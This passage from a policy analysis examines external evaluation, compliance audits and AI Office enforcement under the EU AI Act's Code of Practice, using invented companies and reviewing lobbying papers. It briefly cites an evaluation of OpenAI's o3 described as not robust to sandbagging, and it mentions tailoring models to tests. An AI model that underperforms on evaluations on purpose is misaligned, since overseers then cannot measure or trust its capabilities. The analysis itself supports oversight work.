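A shortage of reviewers does not explain this condition, since private firms routinely review security compliance in banking and cloud services, as Homewood and colleagues point out. When they wrote in May 2025, Anthropic already held an outside certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard, and OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls. The Chapter does not require outsiders by default for security reviews, though it does for model evaluation, where qualified people are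 much scarcer.

The rest of Appendix 4.5 partly compensates, because it calls for actual attacks as well as paperwork. Companies run frequent red-teaming, in which specialists try to break into their networks and buildings. They pay members of the public who find flaws in public-facing systems, and they periodically test the integrity of their own staff. (The Appendix qualifies the first two with "as appropriate".)

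Security is one example of why a company needs both kinds of evidence. Suppose an auditor confirms that a company reviews everyone's access to its model's parameters every six months. The next week, a red team gets in with the password of a contractor who left in the spring. The auditor was right that the reviews take place, but the latest one missed this contractor. If the red team had failed to get in, its report would not show whether the company will remove access for the next contractor who leaves.

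If the company uses no external evaluator, it must justify that in its Model Report, but it doesn't have to justify going without an outside security review. The AI Office may therefore have to judge from the description of the security measures whether the company was right to rely on its own staff.

### A company that follows weak rules

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show which check catches which failure.

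Alder's Framework commits it to asking each new model 300 written questions about dangerous pathogens, and a score of 60% or more puts a model in its top biological tier. Alder runs the test on schedule, the right executives sign the results, and the model scores 44%. But the testers did not fine-tune the model or give it a search tool. With fine-tuning and a search tool, it would score 68%.

An auditor who compares Alder's records with its Framework will find no breach. If Alder publishes that result, customers may take it to mean the model is safe, although the auditor never examined the model.

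The external evaluators must use state-of-the-art elicitation, so they should try the tools that Alder left out and get a score much closer to 68%. Alder must then include the result in its Model Report, where the AI Office can compare it with the 44%.

If Alder claims the model is similarly safe to an older one, it can avoid external evaluation. The remaining checks are the adequacy part of its own Framework assessment and whatever assurance its board receives. An outside adequacy reviewer could also find the flaw, but would need to know enough about elicitation to notice what was missing, and a team of accountants probably wouldn't know enough.

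Alder has followed its Framework but broken the Code, because Appendix 3.2 requires better elicitation than Alder used. An auditor could find this breach by checking Alder against the Code, but not by checking it only against the Framework, so the result of an audit can depend as much on the choice of standard as on the choice of auditor.

### A company that ignores good tests

Birch hires excellent external evaluators and gives them five weeks and a version of its model without safeguards. They find that the model completes 52% of a set of hacking tasks. Under Birch's Framework, the top cyber tier starts at 45%, and models in that tier may be released only to vetted customers. A competitor is about to launch, so Birch's management sells the model to everyone and plans to introduce vetting in two months.

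The tests were right, so more testing would not help. The evaluators' job is to measure what the model can do, and they may never have seen the full Framework.

The AI Office can catch this conflict from documents alone. It has the unredacted Framework, which includes the 45% threshold and the vetting rule, and the Model Report contains the score and Birch's reasons for going ahead. But the report may not arrive until release day, and if Birch qualifies for the 15-business-day delay, the interim version may not include the score.

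People inside Birch could act sooner. Under the arrangement in Measure 8.1, the executive who monitors risk could object and the head of audit could go straight to the board. Neither can stop the release unless Birch has given them that power. The breach should also trigger an early Framework assessment, but the managers who ignored the threshold may also decide whether to start it.

An outside compliance auditor would find the breach easily, though a yearly audit might come months after the release.

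Now suppose Birch does introduce vetting before release and describes it fully in the Model Report. A team of six checks each applicant's identity and employer. Applications pile up, a manager tells the team to approve everyone, and nobody updates the description. The evaluators' results are still accurate and the Framework and the Model Report agree, so the AI Office sees nothing wrong in the documents.

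An outside auditor could pull fifty approved applications, look for evidence that each was checked, and interview the people who did the work. Birch's internal auditors could do the same if they thought of it and the board wanted to know. This case is the best argument for auditing conduct, because neither testing the model nor reading the company's reports is likely to reveal the problem.

One of the six employees might also report it. Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture and gives examples of one rather than a fixed list of duties. The examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe is true. EU whistleblower law applies separately.

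### Compliance audits for platforms and in Illinois

EU law already requires outside audits of conduct for some online services. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the company has met its duties under the Act and any commitments it made under the Act's voluntary codes of conduct. The auditor may need to test a recommendation algorithm, but does so to judge compliance.

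An outsider therefore checks each year whether a social network that signed one of those codes has kept its commitments. An AI company that signs the Code may face no such check, even though the Commission supervises both kinds of company.

The platform audits also differ from a review of a company's Framework because they start with duties set by law, so a company cannot make them easier by promising less. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its Framework relies on a standard the company wrote.

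Illinois has chosen a rule closer to the platform model. Its AI safety law, SB 315, requires large developers of the most capable models to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Developers must also implement, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to DLA Piper (2026). The audit should therefore cover whether a developer follows its own framework, which the Code leaves to self-assessment.

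Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days.

Illinois is less strict than the Code about outside testing. Skadden describes a duty to publish the extent of "any involvement by third-party evaluators", which suggests that a developer can comply by reporting that there was none. The Code normally requires outside tests and leaves outside audits to the company's judgement, while Illinois does the reverse. A developer covered by both would have outsiders test its models and audit its conduct, though Illinois law limits the audit to American duties.

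### Should the Code require compliance audits?

The simplest argument for adding them is that people behave better when they expect someone to check. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. They also note that staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior management. In Birch's case, the people told to approve every application might well mention that instruction to an auditor who asked how they spent their day.

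Audits could also make competition less dangerous. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. If each company could see that the others were following their own safety rules, it would have less reason to skip precautions for fear of falling behind. This would work only if companies published enough of the audit results for competitors to believe them.

Governance audits also stay useful for longer than model tests. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance audits do best on all three counts, since reporting lines and approval procedures change less often. These ratings compare types of audit and don't measure how well any of them works, but they weaken the objection that checking conduct would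 slow companies down.

Opponents can reasonably reply that auditors would have little to check against. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Anthropic's policy in 2025 stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, so it could skip that step without breaching the policy. In Illinois, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those standards were not written for catastrophic risks from AI.

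Published criteria for judging safety frameworks are beginning to appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists features that a good framework should have, such as an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. These criteria help a reviewer judge a company's written framework, but they are less useful for finding out what the company does in practice, such as whether its risk officer has ever delayed a launch.

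Compliance audits could reward vagueness. If a company promises to check its misuse alerts every day and misses two days in a year, its auditor will report a failure, while a competitor that promises to check "regularly" and does so once a month will get a clean report. The Code limits this problem because Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers for the four specified risks, so a company can't be vague about the thresholds that matter most. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers also list every commitment that was too unclear to check, which would include the competitor's promise.

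Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. They would have to pay reviewers, give lawyers time to oversee the documents and take staff away from other work. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the audit is, so they weigh most on small developers. Any company covered by the Illinois law will have to bear much of this expense from 2028 anyway, and could ask the same auditor to cover its Framework under the Code. Security is a more serious concern, because reviewers may learn the weaknesses of the systems that protect a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The study covers third parties in general, so it shows that the danger is real but not how often auditors cause it.

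The hardest problem is false reassurance. Like evaluators, auditors have a reason to please a large client, especially if they also sell it consulting or model evaluations. But they also have a reason to protect their reputation, because companies pay for a respected auditor's name and a scandal can destroy its value. Employees may also stay quiet if they fear retaliation or if their pay depends on the company's share price.

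The choice of auditor makes this worse. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for compliance experience but low for AI expertise, and give evaluation firms such as METR the opposite ratings. They suggest having the two kinds of firm work together. But there are few evaluation firms, and a company that hired its external evaluator to help with the audit would create the conflict of interest that Homewood and colleagues warn about.

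The Big Four already conduct the platform audits, which is some evidence that large professional firms will take on compliance work at technology companies when the law creates demand for it. This answers the objection that nobody would do the job, but not the worry about false reassurance, because a firm that accepts a client may still not examine it thoroughly.

Yearly audits would also have trouble keeping up with AI development. According to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, major models came out roughly every 110 days, so there would be about three releases between audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once those assumptions no longer held.

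The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, its near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and assess risk across the whole company. The two highest levels are, according to the paper, not yet feasible. Only at the very top could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so until then even a good compliance audit could miss something a company was determined to hide.

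The arguments for a narrow audit duty are stronger than those for none. The Code could require an outside check of Framework adherence for companies whose models are acceptable only because of safeguards that people have to operate. The auditor would have to meet the Chapter's definition of independence, work separately from the company's model evaluators and send the findings to the AI Office as well as the board. The Office could partly achieve this without changing the Code by issuing guidance that external assurance is "appropriate" in those cases. The published result should state that the auditor checked the company's conduct and did not test the model, because a company like Alder would still pass the audit.

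## How the AI Office tests and enforces the duties

The AI Office is the only outsider certain to receive both a Signatory's Framework and its Model Reports, because the Code does not require outside auditors. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also had the power to check whether these documents are accurate. This power comes from the AI Act, so it covers every provider, including those that have not signed the Code.

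### From a conversation to a fine

The Office starts with technical compliance dialogues, which are talks with the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls them a "first tool of choice". The Office held these talks throughout the year before enforcement began and may use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

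Engineers may admit to a weak test more readily in a conversation than in a letter that could be used to justify a fine. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company in such talks is fixing a problem or delaying.

The formal powers are in four articles of the Act:

- Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents and information. The request must specify its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
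- Under *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to check compliance, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
- Under Article 93, the Commission requires the company to act. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) mentions reducing the risk, restricting the model's sale, and withdrawing or recalling it.
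- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, a company also risks a fine if it gives misleading information or refuses access to its model.

Suppose the invented company reports in June 2027 that its model completed 30% of the hacking tasks, below its own 35% threshold for its top cyber tier. The company doesn't mention fine-tuning in the report. The Office asks about this, gets a vague answer and formally requests the test records, but still can't tell how well the testers brought out the model's abilities. The Commission then orders access to the model, and its experts fine-tune it and measure 44%. The Commission can now require stronger safeguards and restrict sales until they are in place. It can also fine the company if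 the original evaluation fell short of Article 55.

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. A company might accept that fine to reach the market a month before a competitor. Losing the European market would cost it far more, so the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn under Article 93 is probably the stronger deterrent for the largest providers. The Commission will hesitate to use this power, though, because a withdrawal also breaks the products that other firms have built on the model.

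### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", which must give reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. The Office can then evaluate the model without first finding the company's information insufficient.

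An alert from the scientific panel does not force the Office to act, and the Office can investigate a systemic risk without one. The panel may be most useful as a check on the Office. Staff who have spent a year in friendly talks with a company may be slow to suspect it, and a reasoned warning from scientists is harder for them to ignore than their own private doubts.

### How far the Commission can look inside a model

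*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission conducts evaluations and the proceedings that can lead to a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send requests to a model, and through other technical means, including source code. The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system while using it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. Its decision must specify the conditions and a time limit, and the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

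Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported this breadth on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He cited METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging". CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, objected that the draft gave the Commission unlimited access, and argued that access to a model should be a last resort. That argument fits a compliance check, which Article 92 allows only when other information is insufficient, but not an investigation of systemic risk, which has no such condition.

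The final text requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. This resembles wording a Dutch business association had requested, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging of the Commission's access, so that the provider cannot study the tests and adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe objected that companies need logs to detect intruders, and that Article 55 obliges them to protect their models. The draft referred to disabling "and removing" logging, but the final text mentions only disabling it. Both versions limit this power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

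### Experts who work for the Commission

The experts whom the Commission appoints have a different job from the independent external evaluators whom a Signatory engages under Appendix 3.5.

| | Evaluator engaged by a Signatory | Expert appointed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | The Code | Article 92 of the Act |
| Usual timing | Before release | Whenever the Commission decides |
| Access | Agreed with the Signatory | Specified in a Commission decision |
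| Independence | From the Signatory | From any provider |
| Findings | Reach the AI Office through the Model Report | Go to the Commission |

The Commission finds its experts through a published call for expressions of interest and can keep a standing list of suitable candidates. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's financial rules.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict rule would exclude many of the best candidates, since most of them already work with providers.

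CCIA Europe objected to appointing panel members to test models because the panel's task is to warn the Office about risks. The concern is reasonable when the appointed member also raised the alert, since a scientist who has called a model dangerous may want the tests to confirm it. The Commission could avoid this problem by appointing a different member.

### Which comments changed the final text

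Uuk made seven recommendations on the draft. The final regulation adopts only part of them:

| Recommendation | Final text |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for experts | Partly adopted: experts declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss them |
| Interim measures that clearly cover models already on sale, and remain available during proceedings | Not adopted |
| Confidentiality for firms that complain about a provider | No specific rule |
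| Grounds and limits for periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies | Not adopted, though the text mentions such payments |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Not adopted |
| Evaluation periods that reflect the model's complexity and risk | No specific rule |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not specified, but the general access power is broad enough to allow it |

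On independence, Uuk compared the draft with the European Medicines Agency's rules, which restrict experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Because AI has fewer qualified people, he proposed letting experts come straight from providers until August 2028, but barring them from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment. The final text contains no such bar, so an expert could test a company's model and take a job there the next month.

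The Office could also miss out on information because complainants lack protection. A firm that builds its product on another company's model may be the first to notice that a safeguard has failed, but if it complains, it risks higher prices or losing access to the model. It can ask the Commission to keep its identity confidential, but Uuk wanted confidentiality by default.

Several procedural rules changed in the direction CCIA Europe wanted. The draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, and the final minimum is 21 days. A company may also raise concerns about an appointed expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that ground only if the company's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves its case. Other respondents may have asked for the same changes, so it is unclear who persuaded the Commission.

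### The company's right to defend itself

Before the Commission imposes a fine, it sends the company its preliminary findings and lets it reply. If the invented company receives them on Monday 4 October 2027, the Commission can set a deadline for the reply no earlier than 25 October. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive this limit in complex cases, but the final text does not provide for that.

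The company can then ask to see the Commission's file, which may include confidential documents from competitors. For example, the Commission might argue that the company should have fine-tuned its model because four competitors did. The company needs to test that claim, but its engineers should not learn how the competitors train their models. The regulation therefore normally gives unredacted access only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share what they read with the company. The company gets redacted versions of the documents mentioned in the findings.

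A company that has supplied documents to the Commission can mark the business secrets in them. If the Commission still intends to disclose those secrets, the company has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing them.

The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to ten years in total plus any time the case spends in court. Signatories must keep their main evaluation records for at least ten years after release. If a breach continues for three years after release and the Commission's period is extended to the full ten years, a company could lawfully destroy those records three years before the deadline for a fine.

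The Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary grounds for finding a breach. CCIA Europe argues that the Act grants this power only over AI systems, the finished products, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend it to models. Uuk considers the power essential because harm from a model can spread quickly to everyone who builds on it.

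CCIA Europe's legal argument has some merit, since the regulation exists to implement the Act. But Article 93 already allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale, so a court might accept interim measures as a faster form of the same power. The regulation does not expressly give companies a right to be heard before the Commission orders such measures. A company whose launch is blocked by an order would have a strong reason to challenge it in court.

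### The first requests for information

The Office first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more plausible because his firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

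The requests came in two groups. One covered safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that it also covered protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or taken part in informal dialogues with the Office.

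Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the safety questions went to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about twenty, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The two figures roughly fit the total of more than 30 in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), but Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright group alone.

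Virkkunen added that the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. Appendix 3.5 binds only Signatories, but sending this guidance suggests that the Office also sees outside testing as a way to judge compliance with the Act itself.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a provider of general-purpose models that ignores a simple request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, though a provider of AI systems does not have to answer one.

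A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. In an article published on 2 December 2026, Mätzler still presented the August requests as the sign that enforcement had begun. The Commission could have started an evaluation since then without the public knowing, because the implementing regulation does not require it to announce one.

### What signing changes in practice

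Companies that sign the Code can still receive formal questions from the AI Office. PPC Land lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories, and both received requests. Signing changes what information the Office already has and what the Office and the company are likely to argue about.

For a Signatory, the Office starts with the Framework and the Model Report. If the report contains no random samples from a hacking test, the Office can cite Measure 7.3 and ask for them. The company has already accepted that samples belong in the report, so it and the Office can go straight to discussing what the samples show.

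If a company has not signed the Code, the AI Office may have to start by asking which tests it ran. The company must then show that its own methods satisfy each part of Article 55. If it used no outside evaluators, classified tests by a government laboratory might be an acceptable substitute, but the expertise of its own staff would not be.

The Commission must establish a breach of the Act to fine a Signatory; a breach of the Code alone is not enough. Breaking a commitment still weakens the company's position, because the company had offered that commitment as its way of complying. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take into account commitments made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. A Signatory that made an honest mistake while following the Code therefore has a better case for a smaller fine than a company with no comparable commitments.

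### Can the Office check what it receives?

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If 20 of them can assess model evaluations and each spends 100 days a year on it, the Office has 2,000 staff days a year for this work. If ten companies each send six Model Reports or updates a year, that leaves about 33 staff days for each document, which is enough to read it closely, compare it with others and ask good questions.

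Repeating the tests takes far more work. If testing a model for one risk takes five people 20 days, covering the four specified risks takes 400 working days of staff time. The same 20 staff could do this for five models a year, but would have no time left to read reports. These figures are hypothetical, apart from the 40 staff and the rough number of companies, but the Office would need many more specialists before it could routinely repeat companies' evaluations.

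The AI Office can appoint experts to help it, and Mätzler reports that it has also taken on a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents. But the Office will often be competing with the companies it supervises for the same few specialists.

Computing power may be a smaller obstacle, because the Commission can test a model on the provider's own infrastructure and set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. But the provider controls those machines, so the experts would need enough access to confirm that they are testing the version on sale and not one adjusted for them.

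Until August 2026, the Commission could access models only if companies agreed. According to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*, a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had offered access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic did offer its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission can now compel access.

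More staff would only partly fix the problem of timing. A Model Report can arrive on release day or later, so even a fast evaluation would usually end after people had begun using the model. The dialogues help because the Office can use them to learn about a company's plans and question its methods months before launch.

The Office can make false reporting risky without repeating every test. It could evaluate two or three models a year, choosing some because their reports look weak and others at random. The Commission's experts might then find an unfavourable result that a company left out, even if nothing in its report looked suspicious.

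## How providers and critics have responded

In its first formal letters, in August 2026, the AI Office asked companies about independent external evaluation. This requirement had been one of the most disputed parts of the Code during drafting. Providers wanted to decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, while several campaign groups wanted the Code to make it mandatory. The experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final text and changed the requirement each time.

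### Four versions of the clause

The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to its *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The draft would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The AI Office could have been one of the testers. The quoted clause contained no exemptions, but "sufficient" left it largely unclear how much testing a company owed, or for which risks.

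The experts added detail in a second draft five weeks later, on 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) limited the commitment to "a subset of the systemic risks". A company needed outside assessors for a risk if either it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The second condition would cover, for example, a company without access to classified research on weapons. A company that searched in good faith and found no assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why. That fallback remains in the final Code.

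The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (11 March 2025) made outside assessments the default. Signatories would obtain them "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Under the December draft, a company would have started by asking whether the duty applied.

The final text of July 2025 keeps that structure but replaces "sufficiently safe" with the more detailed tests for a similarly safe model. It also narrows the external evaluators' role from "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" in the March draft to model evaluations alone in Appendix 3.5. External evaluators therefore measure, for example, how many hacking tasks a model completes, but the company need not ask them whether its threat scenarios are realistic or its safety margin is wide enough.

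Evaluators also lost some protections between the December draft and the final text. The draft gave those who tested a model before release "the ability to independently report results" and a guarantee against retaliation. The final text gives comparable rights only to those who get access after release. The draft also required a company to state in its Model Report where it disagreed with its assessors. The final text requires it to explain only whether and how their findings informed its decision.

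### What one word would have changed

The December draft required outside assessment in a broad range of cases, although it can look like the weakest of the four because it made the duty conditional. A company was exempt only if it could show both that its model added no risk and that it had the expertise to assess that risk. The final text exempts a similarly safe model whatever the company's expertise, although the company's own evaluation team must still be qualified.

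Providers also noticed the word, and in a joint paper in February 2025 they asked the experts to make external assessment optional and to encourage it only when both conditions were met. The table compares the three positions, assuming the provider can find a suitable evaluator.

| Model and company | December 2024 draft | Providers' joint paper | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dangerous abilities, expert staff | Required | Optional | Required |
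| New dangerous abilities, too little expertise | Required | Encouraged | Required |
| Similar to an earlier model, expert staff | Not required | Optional | Not required |
| Similar to an earlier model, too little expertise | Required | Optional | Not required |

The meaning of "similar" differs between columns. The December draft allowed a company to compare its model with any model on the EU market, even a dangerous one. The final Code requires the reference model to be safe, which is stricter, but it is looser in the last row.

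Under the joint proposal, the clause would have had almost no effect on the largest developers. A company with hundreds of safety researchers will rarely admit that it lacks the expertise to test its own model, and even a company that did could have ignored the encouragement.

### Did the requirement nearly disappear?

According to some accounts of the drafting, the experts came close to dropping the requirement, but every published draft included it. In a statement of 20 March 2025, the think tank interface (2025) called mandatory external assessment "fiercely contested", which fits those accounts but does not confirm them. The experts published no drafts between March and July, so there is no published text showing what they considered deleting in those four months.

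WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that the third draft, from March, let companies avoid outside assessment on the basis of internal expertise or comparison with "similarly safe" models. If either ground was enough, the March draft was looser than the December one, despite its firmer opening. By July, internal expertise was no longer a ground for exemption.

### Who wrote the lobbying papers

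The companies' arguments are unusually well documented because Germany requires lobbyists to publish position papers they send to its parliament and ministries. Two of these papers, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, name no author. The register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), identifies the filer as Microsoft Deutschland, which sent them to the German economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

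The joint paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is headed "confidential" and written on behalf of "the companies endorsing this letter", none of which it names. Google's German subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). One sentence, on the dangers of detailed technical documentation, also appears word for word in Microsoft's paper from two weeks earlier, so Microsoft probably helped write the joint paper, or the two companies drew on the same talking points. Google had also sent out its own short *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* on 17 February.

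On the other side, the Future of Life Institute also lobbied, registering the goal that the Code should require testing by qualified and independent third parties, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). The institute's comparisons supply much of the public evidence about outside testing, so it is both a source and a campaigner on this question, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

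### Does the Act leave the choice to the provider?

Microsoft made the clearest legal case against mandatory external evaluation in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It argued that the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not prescribe a method, and that recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate". On this reading, requiring external evaluation would go beyond the Act.

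Recital 114 does not use Microsoft's word "choose", and its phrase "as appropriate" does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Microsoft is right if the provider decides, but if the answer depends on the risk, a provider must use external evaluators whenever its own tests would not be good enough. The experts who drafted the Code took the second view, explaining in the notes to their second draft that they had set out the cases in which external assessment was appropriate, in line with "our interpretation of Recital 114".

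A recital is weak support for either side's argument because it cannot create duties. Microsoft had itself complained in February that the draft's copyright rules conflated recitals with "enforceable obligations". That complaint does not quite contradict its own use of a recital, since a recital can help to interpret an article without adding to it. But a company that wants the Code to keep to the articles has to make its case from Article 55, which mentions neither internal nor external evaluators.

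In 2026 the AI Office described external evaluators as a key element under point (b) of that article, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The recital's words about internal or external testing concern adversarial testing, which belongs to point (a), so a provider might be free to run its own adversarial tests and still fail to assess a risk properly without an outsider. But the Office's view does not bind a court, and a key element is not necessarily indispensable, so a provider whose own team had produced equally good evidence could still argue that it had met point (b).

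The companies are right that no article expressly requires outside evaluators, but that alone does not mean the Code oversteps the law, because it describes one way of complying and providers can use another. Their objection would be much stronger if the Code became binding. The Decoder pointed out in 2024 that recital 117 allows the Commission to give a code general validity across the EU, and interpreted this as giving the external tests the force of law. A rule that demands both internal and external testing would then be hard to reconcile with a recital that accepts internal "or" external testing.

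### Security and the "red line"

The companies used their strongest language in the joint paper to object to the December draft's access requirements. They wrote that the draft required them to give outsiders "grey-box and white-box access" as well as "non-restrictive" access. They called this a "red line" because it could create security vulnerabilities and conflict with the draft's own rules on protecting models. They wanted to limit outsiders to APIs.

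This overstated what the experts had proposed. Signatories would have committed only to "working towards" deeper access for more evaluators, after weighing how this could help or harm security. The "non-restrictive" access applied to models already on the market and came with rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. Still, "non-restrictive" was a poor word for access with conditions, and the companies had good reason to ask for a better one.

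How much the API limit would have restricted evaluators depends on what the companies meant by it. A provider can use an API to offer fine-tuning or a version of the model without safeguards, or to offer only the ordinary customer interface. The paper did not specify which kind of access the companies meant.

The companies also wanted to stop assessors from publishing results, arguing that this "could disincentivize necessary cooperation". Security is a poor justification, because an evaluator can report that a model completed 41% of a set of hacking tasks without revealing how to steal the model or what the tasks were. Concern about trade secrets would justify redactions, but the Code should not accept concern about reputation as a reason to restrict publication.

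### Bug bounties and the shortage of evaluators

In both papers, Microsoft proposed that less prescriptive methods should count as external assessment. It named independent research, responsible disclosure, outside contributions to tests run by the company, and bug bounties.

The December draft already encouraged bounties for released models, so the dispute was about whether bounties could replace evaluators. They cannot do so for measuring capabilities before release, because participants work with the protected version of a model and do not learn what it can do without its safeguards. Bounties can still test the safeguards themselves. If a company offered €20,000 to anyone who could make its model explain how to attack a power grid, thousands of people might try, far more than any evaluator could employ. One of them might succeed within a day, which would be excellent evidence about the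 safeguards. But if nobody claimed the prize, the company could not tell whether the safeguards were strong or the prize was too small.

The practical objection was better founded. Microsoft argued that few people outside the companies could assess these risks, that the science was young and that nobody had established criteria for a valid external test. But the last point applies equally to a company's own tests, so it is no reason to prefer them to external ones, especially when the company has a product to sell.

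In its summary, Google warned that mandatory third-party risk assessments would expose intellectual property and create "bottlenecks". It said that "independent testing should be preferred" but did not explain how this would differ from third-party assessment. Google may have wanted something close to the final clause, under which outsiders test the model but do not assess the whole risk.

### What the companies got

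Many of the companies' other requests can also be compared with the final Code.

| Request | Who made it | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Make external assessment optional | Joint paper, Microsoft | Required by default |
| Limit outsiders to APIs | Joint paper | Deeper access "as appropriate" |
| Let the provider decide whether to publish results | Joint paper | Left to the contract before release; limited delay after it |
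| Explain the choice of evaluator only on request | Joint paper | Explained in the Model Report |
| Drop Framework assessments, or at least make them yearly | Joint paper | Yearly |
| Drop targets for staff hours | Microsoft | Dropped |
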